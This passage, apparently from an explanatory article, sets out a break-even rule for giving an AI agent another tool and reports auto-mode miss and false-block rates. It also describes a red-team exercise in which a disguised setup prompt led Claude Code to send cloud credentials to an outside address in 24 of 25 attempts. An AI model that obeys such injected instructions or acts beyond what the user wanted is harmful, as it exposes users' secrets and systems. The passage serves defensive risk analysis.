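In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. If a run contained 200 harmless actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one mistaken block would be 55%. The agent can usually try another route, so mistaken blocks prevent less work than that figure might suggest. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users with auto mode submit about 25% more pull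 requests, although busier developers may be more likely to use it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### A break-even rule for one more tool

Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The shop's owner can use the same division to decide whether to add an observation tool. On average, the tool pays for itself when

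*bL* > *c* + (*qs* + *a*)*D*

The terms are:

- *b*: the added chance, per task, that the agent catches and repairs an error
- *L*: the cost of that error
- *c*: the cost of running the tool for one task
- *q*: the chance that the agent encounters an attack during the task
- *s*: the chance that such an attack succeeds
- *a*: the chance that the agent causes serious harm without an attack
- *D*: the damage that the tool's permissions allow

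Only repaired errors count towards *b*, because agents often fail to fix errors their checks reveal. The risks *qs* and *a* are those the tool adds.

Suppose, with hypothetical values, that *b* is 0.10, *L* is $500, *c* is $5, *q* is 0.001, *s* is 0.01 and *a* is 0.0001. The expected benefit is $50 per task. The costs depend mainly on the permissions:

| Case | Damage allowed | Running cost | Expected loss from attacks | Expected loss from accidents | Total cost |
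|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | $1,000,000 | $5 | $10 | $100 | $115 |
| Broad permissions, perfect injection defence (*s* = 0) | $1,000,000 | $5 | $0 | $100 | $105 |
| Narrow permissions | $10,000 | $5 | $0.10 | $1 | $6.10 |

With broad permissions, the tool isn't worth adding even if no attack can succeed, because accidents account for most of the expected loss. With these values, its break-even point is about $409,000 in possible damage.

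The rule also shows how much of the tool's benefit the owner can give up for safety. With narrow permissions, the tool is still worth using as long as *b* is above 1.22%, so a restriction that reduced the possible damage to $10,000 would be worthwhile even if it removed most of the benefit. But a restriction that only made attacks less likely to succeed, leaving the possible damage at $1,000,000, couldn't make the tool worthwhile here.

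These calculations depend on the accuracy of the estimates. Attackers adapt, so *s* can rise after the owner has measured it, and broader access may attract more of them, which raises *q*. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary setup instructions but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-based defences rely on what the user asked for, and here the user had unknowingly asked for the theft. Blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the theft.

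If the attack success rate *s* were 0.96 instead of 0.01, the total cost per task would be $1,065 with broad permissions and $15.60 with narrow ones. The narrow tool would still be worth adding, even if the owner had underestimated *s* by a factor of almost 100.

The chance of a rare accident is also hard to measure. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01%, the value in the example, would take about 30,000 tasks without an accident. An update to the model or harness might then make the result outdated. At 0.3%, accidents would cost about $3,000 per task with broad permissions and $30 with narrow ones.

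Permissions that are worthwhile on average can also risk a loss that would end the company. Suppose each error costs $2,000 instead of $500, so the expected benefit is $200 per task. Broad permissions now seem worthwhile, with an average gain of $85 per task, or $85,000 over 1,000 tasks. But over those tasks there's also a 10.4% chance of at least one $1,000,000 loss. A large company might accept that risk, but a shop with $300,000 in reserves might not survive the loss. The owner should first rule out any permission that could cause a loss the shop couldn't survive, then use the break-even rule to choose among the rest.
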